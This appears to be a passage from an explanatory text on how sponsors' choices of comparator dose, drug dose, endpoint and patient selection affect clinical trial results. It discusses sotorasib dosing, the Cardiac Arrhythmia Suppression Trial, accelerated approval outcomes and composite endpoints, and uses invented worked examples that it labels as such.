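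Company-funded and publicly funded trials set similar margins, with medians of 1.30 and 1.31. In cancer, *A systematic review of noninferiority margins in oncology clinical trials* found a similar median of 1.29 for outcomes measured as the time until an event, but the margins ranged from 1.05 to 2.05. At the top of that range, a drug could pass even if the trial ruled out only a doubling of the event rate.

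Soonawala and colleagues studied published trials in leading journals, so unpublished failures could have made the new treatments look better than they were. Badly dosed comparators could have had the same effect, because a new drug can match a badly dosed rival without being as good as a properly dosed one. They partly checked for bad dosing by comparing how patients on the standard treatment fared with what the trials' designers had predicted. In company-funded trials, these patients had bad outcomes about as often as predicted (a ratio of 0.97, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.10). This is some evidence that companies did not widely weaken the comparator, but the check would not detect a low dose if the designers had already allowed for it in their prediction.

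## Why are some drugs approved at doses that are later cut?

A company chooses the dose of its own drug as well as its rival's. The dose most likely to succeed in a trial can be higher than the one best for patients, because most pivotal trials are judged on benefit, while patients also have to live with the side effects.

### How benefit and harm change with the dose

A *dose-response curve* shows how a drug's effect changes as the dose rises. The curve for benefit often flattens at higher doses. A drug usually works by attaching to a target in the body, such as an enzyme, and once it occupies most of that target, raising the dose adds little benefit. Harm often keeps rising, partly because higher doses start to affect other targets.

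Suppose a new cancer pill, taken at d milligrams a day, shrinks tumours in a fraction 0.4 × d/(d + 50) of patients and causes severe side effects in a fraction d²/(d² + 600²). The numbers are invented, but pharmacologists often use curves of these shapes. The last column of the table shows the pill's chance of success in a trial with 200 patients per arm, if the control treatment shrinks tumours in 20% of patients.

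| Daily dose | Tumour shrinks | Severe side effects | Chance of winning the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 27% | 3% | 35% |
| 200 mg | 32% | 10% | 78% |
| 400 mg | 36% | 31% | 94% |
| 800 mg | 38% | 64% | 98% |

Doubling the dose from 200 to 400 milligrams shrinks tumours in about 4 more patients in every 100 and gives 21 more a severe side effect. Patients should want the higher dose only if shrinking the tumour matters to them at least roughly six times as much as avoiding the side effect. The higher dose also cuts the company's risk of a failed trial from 22% to 6%.

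However, the company cannot keep raising the dose. At 800 milligrams many patients would stop taking the pill, so the real benefit would probably be smaller than the table shows. The FDA might also reject the drug as too dangerous.

### How companies choose a dose

In most fields, companies use phase 2 trials to look for the dose beyond which more drug adds little benefit, but those trials are often too small to find it. Exemplin, the invented blood pressure pill, lowers blood pressure by 8 points at 10 milligrams and 10 points at 20 milligrams. A trial would need about 1,200 patients per arm to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference, several times as many as most phase 2 trials have in total. If Exemplin's maker cannot tell the two doses apart, it has a good reason to choose the higher one, because its pivotal trial against placebo, with 190 patients per arm, has a 90% chance of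 success at 20 milligrams but only about a 50% chance at 10.

Cancer researchers have traditionally looked for the *maximum tolerated dose* instead, usually by a procedure called 3+3:

1. Three patients take a low dose. For a short period, often three or four weeks, doctors watch for *dose-limiting toxicities*, which are severe or life-threatening side effects of kinds listed in the protocol.
2. If none of the three has one, three new patients take the next dose up.
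3. If one of the three has one, three more patients take the same dose. If all three of them tolerate it, the trial moves up to the next dose.
4. If two or more patients at the same dose have one, the trial stops going up. The maximum tolerated dose is then the next dose down, as long as no more than one patient in six had a dose-limiting toxicity there.

With so few patients, whether a dose passes depends heavily on chance. A dose that causes dose-limiting toxicities in 30% of patients has about a 49% chance of passing, and one that causes them in half of patients has a 17% chance. The result also doesn't depend on whether any patient's tumour shrinks.

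The 3+3 procedure remains common. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* examined 256 trials from 2020 to 2022 and found that about 74% of those testing rising doses used it. Cancer trials also rarely assign early doses at random. *Assessing the reporting quality of early phase dose-finding trial protocols* found that 5% of cancer protocols used randomisation while raising the dose, compared with 67% of protocols in other fields.

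### Why the tradition fits targeted drugs badly

FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), a guidance for companies developing cancer drugs, traces the tradition to chemotherapy. The benefit of those drugs usually rose steeply with the dose, and patients and doctors accepted severe toxicity because they had no effective alternative.

Most newer cancer drugs target a specific molecule that the cancer depends on, and their benefit can level off well below the maximum tolerated dose. Ibrutinib, a pill for some blood cancers, is an example. Levêque (2025), in *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents*, reports that about 140 milligrams a day fully occupied the drug's target in an early trial, but the approved dose for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia is 420 milligrams. The lower dose might not control the disease as well, since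 the target could be harder to reach outside the blood.

Patients may also take these drugs for years. Mild diarrhoea would not count as a dose-limiting toxicity in a phase 1 trial, but after a year of it a patient may stop taking the drug and lose its benefit. Among oral cancer drugs that FDA approved between 2002 and 2015, 45% of patients in phase 3 trials needed a lower dose because of side effects, according to Levêque. Lowering the dose limits the harm from a high starting dose, but only after the drug has made the patient ill.

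### How often doses change after approval

Cross and colleagues (2002) studied 354 drugs that the FDA approved between 1980 and 1999 and found that the dosage of 21% of them changed after approval. About 80% of these changes were reductions for safety, according to *Lower-dose prescriptions in the post-marketing situation and the influencing factors thereon*. So roughly one drug in six reached the market at a dose that was later cut for safety reasons.

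More recent counts focus on cancer drugs, which the FDA often approves while requiring the company to study the dose afterwards. *US FDA's Dose Optimization Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments of Oncology Approvals* (Gendy, Nomura and colleagues, 2024) found such studies attached to 14 of the 42 new cancer drugs approved between 2010 and 2015, and to 15 of the 94 approved between 2016 and 2022. It also checked the labels of 24 products, the 14 from the first period and 10 approved between 2016 and 2019. Nine labels had changed in a relevant way, 12 had not, and for three there was no result to assess.

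These figures cannot be compared with those of Cross and colleagues, because a "relevant" change could be new safety wording with no change in dose. The list of required studies also seems incomplete, since it omits the lung cancer drug sotorasib, for which FDA required a dose comparison. Gendy and colleagues work for the drug company Merck.

Wider definitions give higher figures. *Dose Optimization of Targeted Therapies for Oncologic Indications* cites an analysis by the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, which found that the FDA required more dosing data for 78 of 132 new cancer drugs approved between 2012 and 2022. The share of these requirements that called for studies of lower doses rose greatly, from 22.2% in 2012–2015 to 55.6% in 2020–2022, or 71.4% according to Clinical Leader (2024).

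Some of the cuts were substantial. The FDA approved cabazitaxel, a chemotherapy drug, in 2010 at 25 milligrams per square metre of body surface. The agency required a comparison with a lower dose because of infections and damage to blood cells, and in 2017 the recommended dose fell to 20 milligrams. The dose of ceritinib, a lung cancer pill, fell from 750 milligrams on an empty stomach to 450 milligrams with food. Food can increase how much of a drug the body absorbs, so the amount reaching patients' blood may have fallen by less than the dose.

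A small reduction in dose can also prevent many severe side effects. Levêque describes a trial that compared doses of 6.4 and 5.4 milligrams of trastuzumab deruxtecan per kilogram of body weight in 152 lung cancer patients. Severe side effects affected 59% of patients at the higher dose and 32% at the lower one, while tumours responded about equally often. The lower dose became the approved one for that cancer.

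### Sotorasib

Sotorasib was the first approved drug against KRAS G12C, a mutation that occurs in about 13% of patients with the most common type of lung cancer. *Dose Optimization in Oncology Drug Development* describes the first trial, in which the drug's maker, Amgen, tested daily doses of 180, 360, 720 and 960 milligrams. No patient had side effects severe enough to limit the dose, so the trial didn't find a maximum tolerated dose. There was also no sign that higher doses worked better, but Amgen chose the 960-milligram dose for further testing.

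In a trial with no control group, tumours shrank substantially in 36% of patients taking 960 milligrams. The FDA approved that dose in May 2021 under its accelerated approval programme, which accepts early evidence that later trials must confirm. It also required Amgen to complete, by October 2022, a randomised trial comparing that dose with a lower one.

Hochmair, Vermaelen and colleagues (2023), in *Sotorasib 960 mg versus 240 mg in pretreated KRAS G12C advanced NSCLC*, reported the results for 209 patients.

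| | 960 mg | 240 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour shrank substantially | 32.7% | 24.8% |
| Median time until the cancer grew or the patient died | 5.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Median survival | 13.0 months | 11.7 months |
| Severe side effects from the drug | 35.6% | 19.2% |
| Diarrhoea from the drug | 35.6% | 21.2% |
| Stopped the drug because of side effects | 12.5% | 9.6% |

The extra harm from the higher dose is fairly clear, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference in severe side effects of about 4 to 28 percentage points. The extra benefit is unclear, because the interval for the difference in tumour response runs from about 4 points in favour of the lower dose to 20 points in favour of the higher one. The risk of death was 25% lower on the higher dose, but the interval runs from 47% lower to 7% higher.

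Even if the 8-point difference in response is real, a trial of this size had only about a one in four chance of detecting it. For a 90% chance, Amgen would have needed nearly 700 patients per arm. The trial was therefore unlikely to show which dose was better, and an unclear result left the approved dose in place.

In a study funded by Amgen, Hochmair and colleagues concluded that 960 milligrams had a more favourable balance of benefit and risk than 240 milligrams. Their 2023 abstract said the higher dose had "improved" survival. Their journal article, *Sotorasib (960 mg or 240 mg) once daily in patients*, called survival numerically longer and said that the study was not designed for formal tests. It also reported that four times the dose produced blood levels only 1.3 times as high. This makes a large survival benefit less plausible, and Levêque finds it hard to understand why the higher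 dose was kept. Hochmair and colleagues also support the higher dose with a bowel cancer trial in which both doses, combined with another drug, delayed the cancer's growth, but the higher dose had the greater benefit.

Meanwhile, Amgen had asked FDA for full approval based on a trial against docetaxel, an older chemotherapy drug. FDA (2023) objected that many docetaxel patients had dropped out early, and that sotorasib delayed the cancer's progression only about five weeks longer than docetaxel, less than the six weeks between scans. FDA's advisers voted 10 to 2 that this result could not be reliably interpreted, according to CancerNetwork's *FDA ODAC Votes Against Sotorasib PFS Data for KRAS G12C-Mutated NSCLC* (2023). In December, Amgen (2023) announced that FDA had refused full approval and wanted another confirmatory trial by February 2028. FDA also ruled that Amgen had met the requirement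 to compare doses, and the dose stayed at 960 milligrams.

In a letter to Amgen, US Senator Richard Durbin (2024) suggested a financial motive. He noted that sotorasib's launch price was $17,900 a month and argued that a switch to 240 milligrams, a quarter as many tablets, would cut Amgen's revenue from the drug by 75%. That assumes the price per milligram stays the same, and he asked Amgen to promise not to raise it. He also cited Veterans Health Administration data in which patients whose dose was reduced lived longer, though this may be partly because patients who live longer have more time in which a doctor might reduce their dose.

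Durbin also asked why Amgen had applied for patents on lower doses. Amgen (2022) sought to patent a daily dose of 240 milligrams in an application whose earliest filing was in March 2021, two months before the FDA approved 960 milligrams. So Amgen thought the lower dose worth protecting. It may simply have been preparing to compare the two doses, since the draft protocol for that comparison was due in April.

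### Project Optimus

In 2021 FDA's cancer centre launched *Project Optimus* to move companies away from the maximum tolerated dose. FDA published draft guidance in January 2023 and the final version in August 2024. It recommends comparing several doses before approval, preferably in a randomised trial, and considering mild but persistent side effects and how often patients interrupt treatment. If companies waited until after approval, many more people would take a poorly chosen dose, and the comparison might be harder to complete.

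The trial does not need enough patients to prove that one dose is better than another, or no worse. This makes it affordable, but its results can be as unclear as sotorasib's. The guidance is not binding, but FDA warns that it may put a trial on hold if the company has not justified the dose, and that companies in faster-approval programmes are still expected to do this work.

Companies have objected that some patients with deadly cancers would get doses too low to help them, according to Gendy and colleagues. Other critics worry about enrolling patients at several doses before anyone knows whether the drug works. These concerns are serious for a drug whose benefit rises steeply with dose, but less so when the first patients have already responded at low doses, as with sotorasib.

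It is not yet clear how much practice has changed. In *Sotorasib the Poster Child for Project Optimus*, the cancer doctors Strohbehn, Lichter and Ratain declared the era of the maximum tolerated dose over. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* gives some support, reporting that the share of early cancer protocols with a formal plan to optimise the dose rose from under 20% in 2021 to more than half by 2024. It credits the final guidance, but that came out too late in 2024 to explain most of the rise. Having a plan also does not guarantee that a trial will compare doses well.

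*Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 722 papers on dose-finding methods published since 1990. Simple rule-based procedures like 3+3 made up less than 10% of the new designs, yet most actual dose-finding trials in 2020–2022 still used 3+3, so a lack of statistical methods is not the obstacle. Many of those trials were probably planned before Project Optimus began. Fewer dose cuts after approval would be the best evidence that Project Optimus is working, but many drugs that entered their first trials after 2021 have not been on sale long enough to tell.

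### Strategy, haste or habit?

Habit is part of the explanation. About 161 of the 256 phase 1 trials from 2020 to 2022 used the 3+3 design, but industry sponsored only 141 of the 256. At least about 20 of the trials that used 3+3 therefore had other sponsors, which usually have no drug to sell.

Most of the dose changes that Cross and colleagues found were reductions, which looks more like bias than carelessness. But approved doses would tend to be too high even if companies were equally likely to err in either direction. A drug tested at too low a dose tends to fail its trial and never reach the market, while one tested at too high a dose can pass and have its dose cut later.

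Patients' preference for the highest dose made sense for chemotherapy, but once a drug's benefit has levelled off, a higher dose doesn't make the treatment stronger. Mark Ratain told Precision Oncology News, in *FDA Guiding Industry to Optimize Cancer Drug Dosing in Precision Oncology Era*, that FDA's cancer regulators had shared the "mistaken belief" that more was better. He said they had also wanted new drugs quickly and had not made the dose a priority.

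Speed is a better reason than cost for approving a drug before comparing doses. The sotorasib comparison finished about two years after approval, and patients in it typically lived for about one year. Waiting for the result would have denied many people the drug, although Amgen could have started the comparison earlier. Adusumilli and Vemulapati use a median cost of $41,000 per participant, which puts the cost of a 209-patient trial at about $8.6 million. Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, spent $124 million on sotorasib in 2022 alone, according to Durbin.

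Once a drug is on sale, the company's incentive to make it easier to tolerate depends partly on whether it has rivals. Dasatinib, a leukaemia pill, went from 70 milligrams twice a day to 100 milligrams once a day after a trial found the same benefit with fewer side effects. It competes with several similar pills, so a patient who cannot tolerate it can switch to another company's drug. Sotorasib had no direct competitor when the FDA approved it, so Amgen had less commercial reason to make it easier to tolerate.

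## How does the choice of endpoint change the answer?

More tumours shrank on 960 milligrams of sotorasib than on 240, but patients on the two doses went about equally long before their cancer grew or they died. Which dose looks better depends partly on the endpoint, which the sponsor usually proposes. A surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, can make success easier to show. So can a composite endpoint, which combines several events.

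### What a surrogate saves

Exemplin's maker needs far fewer patients to show that the pill lowers blood pressure than to show that it prevents strokes. It can also measure blood pressure after twelve weeks, while strokes take years to accumulate. Patients benefit too if a good drug reaches them sooner.

Surrogate endpoints include blood pressure, tumour size and blood sugar, which was the surrogate used for the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* explains that the FDA can grant full approval based on a surrogate known to predict clinical benefit, and accelerated approval based on one that is only "reasonably likely" to predict it.

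### Why correlation is not enough

Suppose that 10% of heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 4% of survivors without them. A drug that stops the extra beats will cut deaths in the first group from 10% to 4% only if the extra beats cause the extra deaths. If damaged heart muscle causes both, 10% of the group will still die. If the drug also harms the heart in some other way, more than 10% will die, even though the patients' heartbeats look healthier.

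To validate a surrogate, researchers have to show that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* explains that this takes randomised trials because, in observational data, a patient's general health can influence the choice of treatment, the surrogate and survival. With enough randomised trials, researchers can check whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also lengthened life most.

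*Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* describes the numerical standard that IQWiG, the German institute that assesses new drugs, uses to judge surrogate endpoints. IQWiG considers a surrogate highly reliable if the correlation between the effect on the surrogate and the effect on survival has a 95% confidence interval whose lower end is at least 0.85. It considers the surrogate invalid if the upper end is no more than 0.70. At a correlation of 0.85, the effect on the surrogate accounts for about 72% of the variation in the effect on survival, and at 0.70 it accounts for about half.

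The same review says researchers should validate a surrogate separately for each class of drug and each line of treatment. Researchers cannot do this for the first drug in a new class, because the necessary trials do not exist yet.

### The trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats

The heartbeat example resembles a real case. Extra beats after a heart attack can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and often fatal rhythm, so doctors had a plausible reason to suppress the extra beats with drugs. The FDA approved one such drug, flecainide, in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

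The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a government agency, began a pilot study of four drugs in 1982. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, notes that the pilot's 500 patients were too few to show whether any drug affected deaths. The full trial began in 1987. The researchers first gave patients the drugs in a run-in period and kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. So treatment had already succeeded, as judged by the surrogate, in everyone who entered the main trial. The researchers then assigned 755 patients to flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 to placebo.

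After ten months on average, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). That is 83 deaths per 1,000 patients on the drugs, compared with 35 on placebo. The American College of Cardiology's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), gives one-year survival as 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo. The researchers stopped both drugs in 1989. They continued testing a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that trial early too, after more patients died on the drug.

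Non-fatal problems, including fainting and new heart attacks, were about equally common on the drugs and on placebo. A trial that counted only those problems would not have revealed the danger. Most doctors would have missed it too, because an 8% death rate among heart attack survivors might not have looked unusual without a placebo group for comparison.

CAST shows that a treatment can improve a plausible surrogate and still kill people, but it covered only a narrow group of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended the result to other kinds of heart disease. Scholars also disagree about how much the companies contributed to the mistake. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts Holman's argument that the episode was a case of massive sponsorship bias. But a sincere, mistaken theory could have led doctors to the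 same prescriptions. Still, a company whose drug was already on sale had little to gain from a trial that counted deaths, and a public agency had to start one.

### Approval first, proof later

In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions and fill an unmet need. The company has to show an effect on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit, and must then verify the benefit in a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial verifies the benefit, and can withdraw the approval if it doesn't.

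Cancer drugs made up more than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020. Most of these cancer approvals rely on the *response rate*, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. Others rely on *progression-free survival*, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* points out that tumours rarely shrink on their own, so researchers can credit the shrinkage to the drug even without a control group. But a tumour that shrinks may soon grow back, and a drug's side effects may shorten life by more than the shrinkage lengthens it.

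Most of these drugs have not been shown to lengthen life. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) followed 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. By November 2024, trials had found longer survival for 27 of them (30%) and no such benefit for 30 (33%), while the effect on survival was unknown for the other 33 (37%). The FDA had converted 51 of the 90 to regular approval, but only 25 of those had evidence of longer survival.

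The results are similar over a longer period. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined 102 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022 and later won regular approval. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival for 34 of them, or a third. Another 30 uses had been withdrawn. If none of those lengthened life, the share falls to about a quarter.

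The FDA often accepts a second surrogate as confirmation of the first. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), a report by the American Association for Cancer Research, describes a Harvard study of 48 conversions from accelerated to regular approval. Progression-free survival supported 44% of them and overall survival 40%. Seven rested on tumour response, and one was granted despite a negative confirmatory trial. Among 46 uses that had had at least five years for confirmation, 63% had regular approval but only 43% had shown a clinical benefit.

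The confirmatory trial may not even test the drug in the patients for whom the FDA first approved it. In 62% of conversions to regular approval, the approved use changed, most often to an earlier stage of treatment for the same cancer. Patients who have already tried other drugs may then never learn whether the new one helps them.

These counts probably understate how many of the drugs work. Naci and colleagues required a statistically significant survival benefit, which a small trial can easily miss. Many trials also allow *crossover*, in which control patients switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which narrows any difference in survival. A drug can also help people without lengthening their lives. In Tibau and colleagues' study, 14 of the 35 confirmatory trials that reported on quality of life found an improvement. 46 of 98 confirmatory trials showed a high benefit on a European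 scale that also considers side effects and quality of life.

The argument for accelerated approval is that patients get drugs sooner. Tibau and colleagues cite an estimate that it brings important drugs to market about three years earlier, although the prostate cancer review mentioned above cites an analysis that found surrogates save fairly little time. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave about 179,000 Medicare patients some 76,000 extra years of life in total. One use each of nivolumab, pembrolizumab and pemetrexed accounted for 68% of that gain. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

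Drugs whose confirmatory trials showed longer survival also tended to convert to regular approval sooner, after a median of 2.2 years compared with 3.7 years for the rest. A long delay is therefore weak evidence that a drug does not extend survival.

*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. Patients with solid tumours did better on most of the accelerated-approval drugs studied than on existing treatments. But the evidence came from ordinary medical practice, where healthier patients may be more likely to get the new drug, and the team included employees of Genentech, which sells cancer drugs.

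### FDA's recent advice on survival

FDA's draft guidance *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (August 2025) recommends overall survival as the primary endpoint when feasible. Overall survival suits cancers that kill quickly, but a trial in a slow-growing cancer might have to run for an impractically long time to measure it.

The larger change concerns trials whose primary endpoint is something other than survival. FDA wants companies to design every randomised cancer trial so that it can also check whether the drug shortens life, because some drugs have acted against tumours while their toxicity did more harm than good. The company should state in advance how large an increase in the death rate it wants to rule out, and collect enough data to do so. If the drug has no effect on survival, a trial needs about 610 deaths to have a 90% chance of ruling out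 a 30% increase.

This moves part of the burden of proof to the company, which gives it a reason to want more data on deaths. But the company proposes the threshold, and a lenient one would let a harmful drug pass, just as a wide noninferiority margin can let through a less effective drug. FDA asks companies to justify the threshold and discuss their plans with its reviewers, and advises them to limit crossover. When a drug's effect on survival remains very uncertain, FDA suggests accelerated approval may be the best route until better data arrive.

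The FDA's guidance on overall survival is not binding, and some groups asked in public comments for more flexibility in choosing endpoints (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders ask for flexibility, more examples in FDA guidance on overall survival*).

### Are companies' results better on surrogates?

If surrogate endpoints help sponsors, the gap in effect size between company-funded trials and others should be widest in trials that use them. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, tested this on 509 two-arm trials published in three leading medical journals between 2013 and 2015. They calculated each trial's odds ratio for a good outcome, so a ratio above 1 means a benefit.

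| Endpoint | Company funding only | Mixed funding | Nonprofit funding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical, all trials | 1.50 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Surrogate, all trials | 3.72 | 1.57 | 1.62 |
| Clinical, drug trials | 1.55 | 1.37 | 1.29 |
| Surrogate, drug trials | 4.10 | 2.01 | 1.66 |

The gap on surrogates is large. If 40% of control patients reached the target, an odds ratio of 3.72 would mean that 71% of treated patients reached it, and one of 1.62 would mean 52%. Companies used surrogates only a little more often than others in this sample (26% of trials, against 20% to 22%), but the size of the effect differed in the trials that used them.

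Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado conclude that the funding gap in drug trials comes mainly from surrogate endpoints, and that there is no difference on clinical endpoints. But there seems to be a gap on clinical endpoints too, though a much smaller one. Their confidence intervals for clinical endpoints in drug trials run from 1.43 to 1.67 with company funding and from 1.18 to 1.43 with nonprofit funding, and a standard comparison of the two results gives a p-value of about 0.004. A gap on clinical endpoints also weakens their argument that companies cannot have better drugs, which relied on finding none.

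Much confounding remains because these trials, unlike those within a single meta-analysis, covered different diseases, drugs and comparators. An antiviral that clears a virus from nearly everyone would have a huge odds ratio even in a fair trial, and a few such drugs could account for much of the gap. Only 11 nonprofit drug trials used surrogates, compared with 31 company trials. An adjusted analysis still found odds ratios about a quarter lower in nonprofit trials than in company trials, but it did not adjust for the disease or the comparator. The study is therefore consistent with the idea that companies pick flattering surrogates, but it doesn't show that they do.

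### How a composite can mislead

Progression-free survival is a composite as well as a surrogate, because it counts tumour growth and death. In heart disease, composites usually combine death with events such as heart attacks and hospital admissions. Suppose exemplin's maker runs a long trial with 2,000 patients per arm, and no patient has more than one of these events.

| Event | Placebo | Exemplin |
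|---|---|---|
| Death | 40 | 42 |
| Stroke | 60 | 60 |
| Hospital admission for chest pain | 200 | 138 |
| Any of these | 300 | 240 |

The composite fell by 20%, which would happen by chance only about once in 200 trials of an inert drug. The company could truthfully report that exemplin reduced "death, stroke or hospital admission for chest pain". But the drug prevented no strokes, and two more patients died on it than on placebo.

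Real composites often have this structure. *Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials* (Ferreira-González, Busse and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 114 trials and ranked the components by importance to patients. On average, treatments cut the risk of death by 8% and the risk of the mildest events by 33%. The milder events were also more common, so they influenced the total most. In 54% of the 84 composites with enough data, the components differed substantially both in importance and in how much the treatment affected them.

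These differences had no statistically significant link to industry funding, but only 15 of the trials declared purely nonprofit funding, too few for a sensitive comparison.

A careful reader can spot the problem if the report gives figures for each component. In *Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials* (2010), Cordoba, Schwartz and colleagues examined 40 trials published in 2008 and found that only 24 reports gave reliable figures for both the composite and its components. They judged the components to be of unequal importance in 28 trials, 20 of which combined death with hospital admission or with procedures that require it. In 16 trials the composite was statistically significant but its most important component was not, and 11 of the 16 abstracts wrongly implied that the treatment had improved that component too.

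In 13 reports, the definition of the composite changed between the abstract, the methods and the results. In four trials, the researchers admitted to creating the composite afterwards. In one of these trials, they had planned to count sudden death, heart attack, angina and chest pain, which gave a p-value of 0.68. A new composite of heart attack, stroke and sudden death gave 0.008, and they mentioned only this one in the abstract.

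Lower cost can excuse the use of a surrogate endpoint, but choosing a composite endpoint after seeing the data saves no money. Companies helped fund at least 24 of the 40 trials, but they are not necessarily responsible for this practice, because university researchers also prefer significant results.

More recent trials have some of the same faults. *Composite outcome measures in high-impact critical care randomised controlled trials* covers 194 trials published between 2012 and 2022. Of these, 39% used a composite outcome, and only about half of those described it as a composite. But the trials that used composites were about as likely to have significant results as the others (about 20% compared with 18%).

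### Composites can also hide an effect

A treatment that changes the death rate can look ineffective if the composite endpoint includes many events that the treatment does not affect. In *Prevalence of bias attributable to composite outcome in clinical trials*, Silva, Conceição and colleagues (2025) studied 91 trials from 2019 and 2020 whose composites included death. They divided the logarithm of the relative risk for the composite by the logarithm of the relative risk for death. This ratio is 1 if the two effects match, above 1 if the composite overstates the effect on deaths, and negative if the effects point in opposite directions.

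In 23 trials (25%), the effect on the composite endpoint did not match the effect on deaths. The composite understated the effect on deaths in 17 of these trials and showed an effect in the opposite direction in six. It did not significantly overstate the effect in any. In one trial, hydrocortisone reduced deaths among premature babies from 45 to 28 but barely changed a composite of death and lung disease. In another, patients whose doctors reopened their arteries with a catheter were 35% more likely to die than patients who had bypass surgery, but the composite showed no significant difference.

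This is useful evidence that composites don't always exaggerate a treatment's benefit. But the method can hardly detect the exemplin problem. When a treatment has almost no effect on deaths, the calculation divides by a number close to zero, and the result is too imprecise to count as a mismatch. Many of the mismatches it did detect are based on few deaths. In 16 of the 23 trials, the difference in deaths could have been due to chance.

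The main argument for composites is that they make important trials possible. *Unstable Angina as a Component of Primary Composite Endpoints* points out that death rates from heart disease have fallen, so a trial that counts only deaths may need too many patients or too many years. If exemplin cut every event in the table by 20%, a trial would need about 2,700 patients per arm to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect on the composite, but about 23,200 to have the same chance of detecting the effect on deaths. With a composite, researchers also don't have to choose arbitrarily between events such as strokes and heart attacks. A composite works best when its components matter about equally to patients and the treatment is expected to affect them similarly.

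A composite endpoint can measure something worthwhile even when most of the benefit comes from one of its parts. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* describes EMPEROR-Preserved, a trial of empagliflozin for heart failure in which 415 patients on the drug and 511 on placebo died of cardiovascular causes or were admitted to hospital with heart failure. The drug group had 93 fewer patients admitted and 25 fewer cardiovascular deaths, but chance could explain the difference in deaths. Most of the proven benefit was therefore in admissions, which patients still have good reason to avoid.

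The usual analysis counts only each patient's first event, so it ignored 148 deaths that followed an admission. The *win ratio*, a newer method, compares patients in pairs, first on death and then, if that is a tie, on milder events. But in the exemplin trial, both patients would survive in about 96% of pairs, so milder events would still settle most of the comparisons.

### Who has to accept the endpoint

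A company that wants approval cannot choose an endpoint entirely on its own. The FDA publishes a table of surrogates that it may accept, updated twice a year, and its reviewers can object to a composite endpoint before the trial starts. If a surrogate the FDA accepted later proves misleading, the agency shares the responsibility. This is another reason the use of a surrogate is weak evidence that a company set out to make its drug look better than it is.

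Payers do not have to accept the regulator's choice of endpoint, and their assessors increasingly want proof that a surrogate predicts survival or quality of life. *The evolution of cancer therapies and their Implications for health technology assessment* explains that assessors need good evidence to estimate what a drug is worth. In Australia, for example, the regulator can grant provisional approval on early surrogate results, so assessors may have to make that estimate before anyone knows whether the drug lengthens life.

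## How does the choice of patients change the answer?

A drug's measured benefit depends on who takes part in the trial, even when the comparator, dose and endpoint are fixed. Sponsors can recruit the patients most likely to show an effect, or first give everyone the drug for a few weeks and drop those who cannot tolerate it. FDA calls such practices enrichment and says almost every trial involves some form of it. The agency's guidance for companies, *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019), leaves the decision to use enrichment largely to the sponsor.

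### Three aims of enrichment

A sponsor may reduce noise by, for example, recruiting only patients whose blood pressure is steady from one visit to the next. It may also recruit patients who are likely to have the event the trial counts, such as a stroke (*prognostic enrichment*), or patients who are likely to respond to the drug (*predictive enrichment*).

The table applies each method to exemplin in a trial against placebo with 90% power. It assumes that choosing steadier patients reduces the standard deviation from 15 points to 12, that high-risk patients have an 8% chance of a stroke instead of 2%, and that exemplin lowers blood pressure by 8 points in half of patients and by 2 points in the other half.

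| Aim | Benefit in all patients | Benefit in chosen patients | Patients needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce noise | 5 points | 5 points | 120 instead of 190 |
| Pick patients likely to have a stroke | 0.5 fewer strokes per 100 | 2 fewer strokes per 100 | 3,400 instead of 14,400 |
| Pick patients likely to respond | 5 points | 8 points | 75 instead of 190 |

Choosing steady patients reduces noise without changing the estimated benefit, as long as they respond to the drug like everyone else. But sponsors often reduce noise by leaving out people who have other illnesses or take other medicines. The FDA warns that such trials may provide too little information about the elderly and others who will take the drug once it is on sale.

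Exemplin prevents a quarter of strokes both in the high-risk patients selected by prognostic enrichment and in ordinary patients. That is 2 fewer strokes per 100 high-risk patients but only 0.5 fewer per 100 ordinary patients, so a doctor who expected the same reduction of 2 in ordinary patients would overestimate the benefit fourfold. The relative benefit can also differ between groups. Enalapril, a standard heart failure drug, cut deaths by 40% in a trial of only 253 very ill patients. Later trials in healthier patients needed 2,000 to 4,000 people and found a smaller relative effect.

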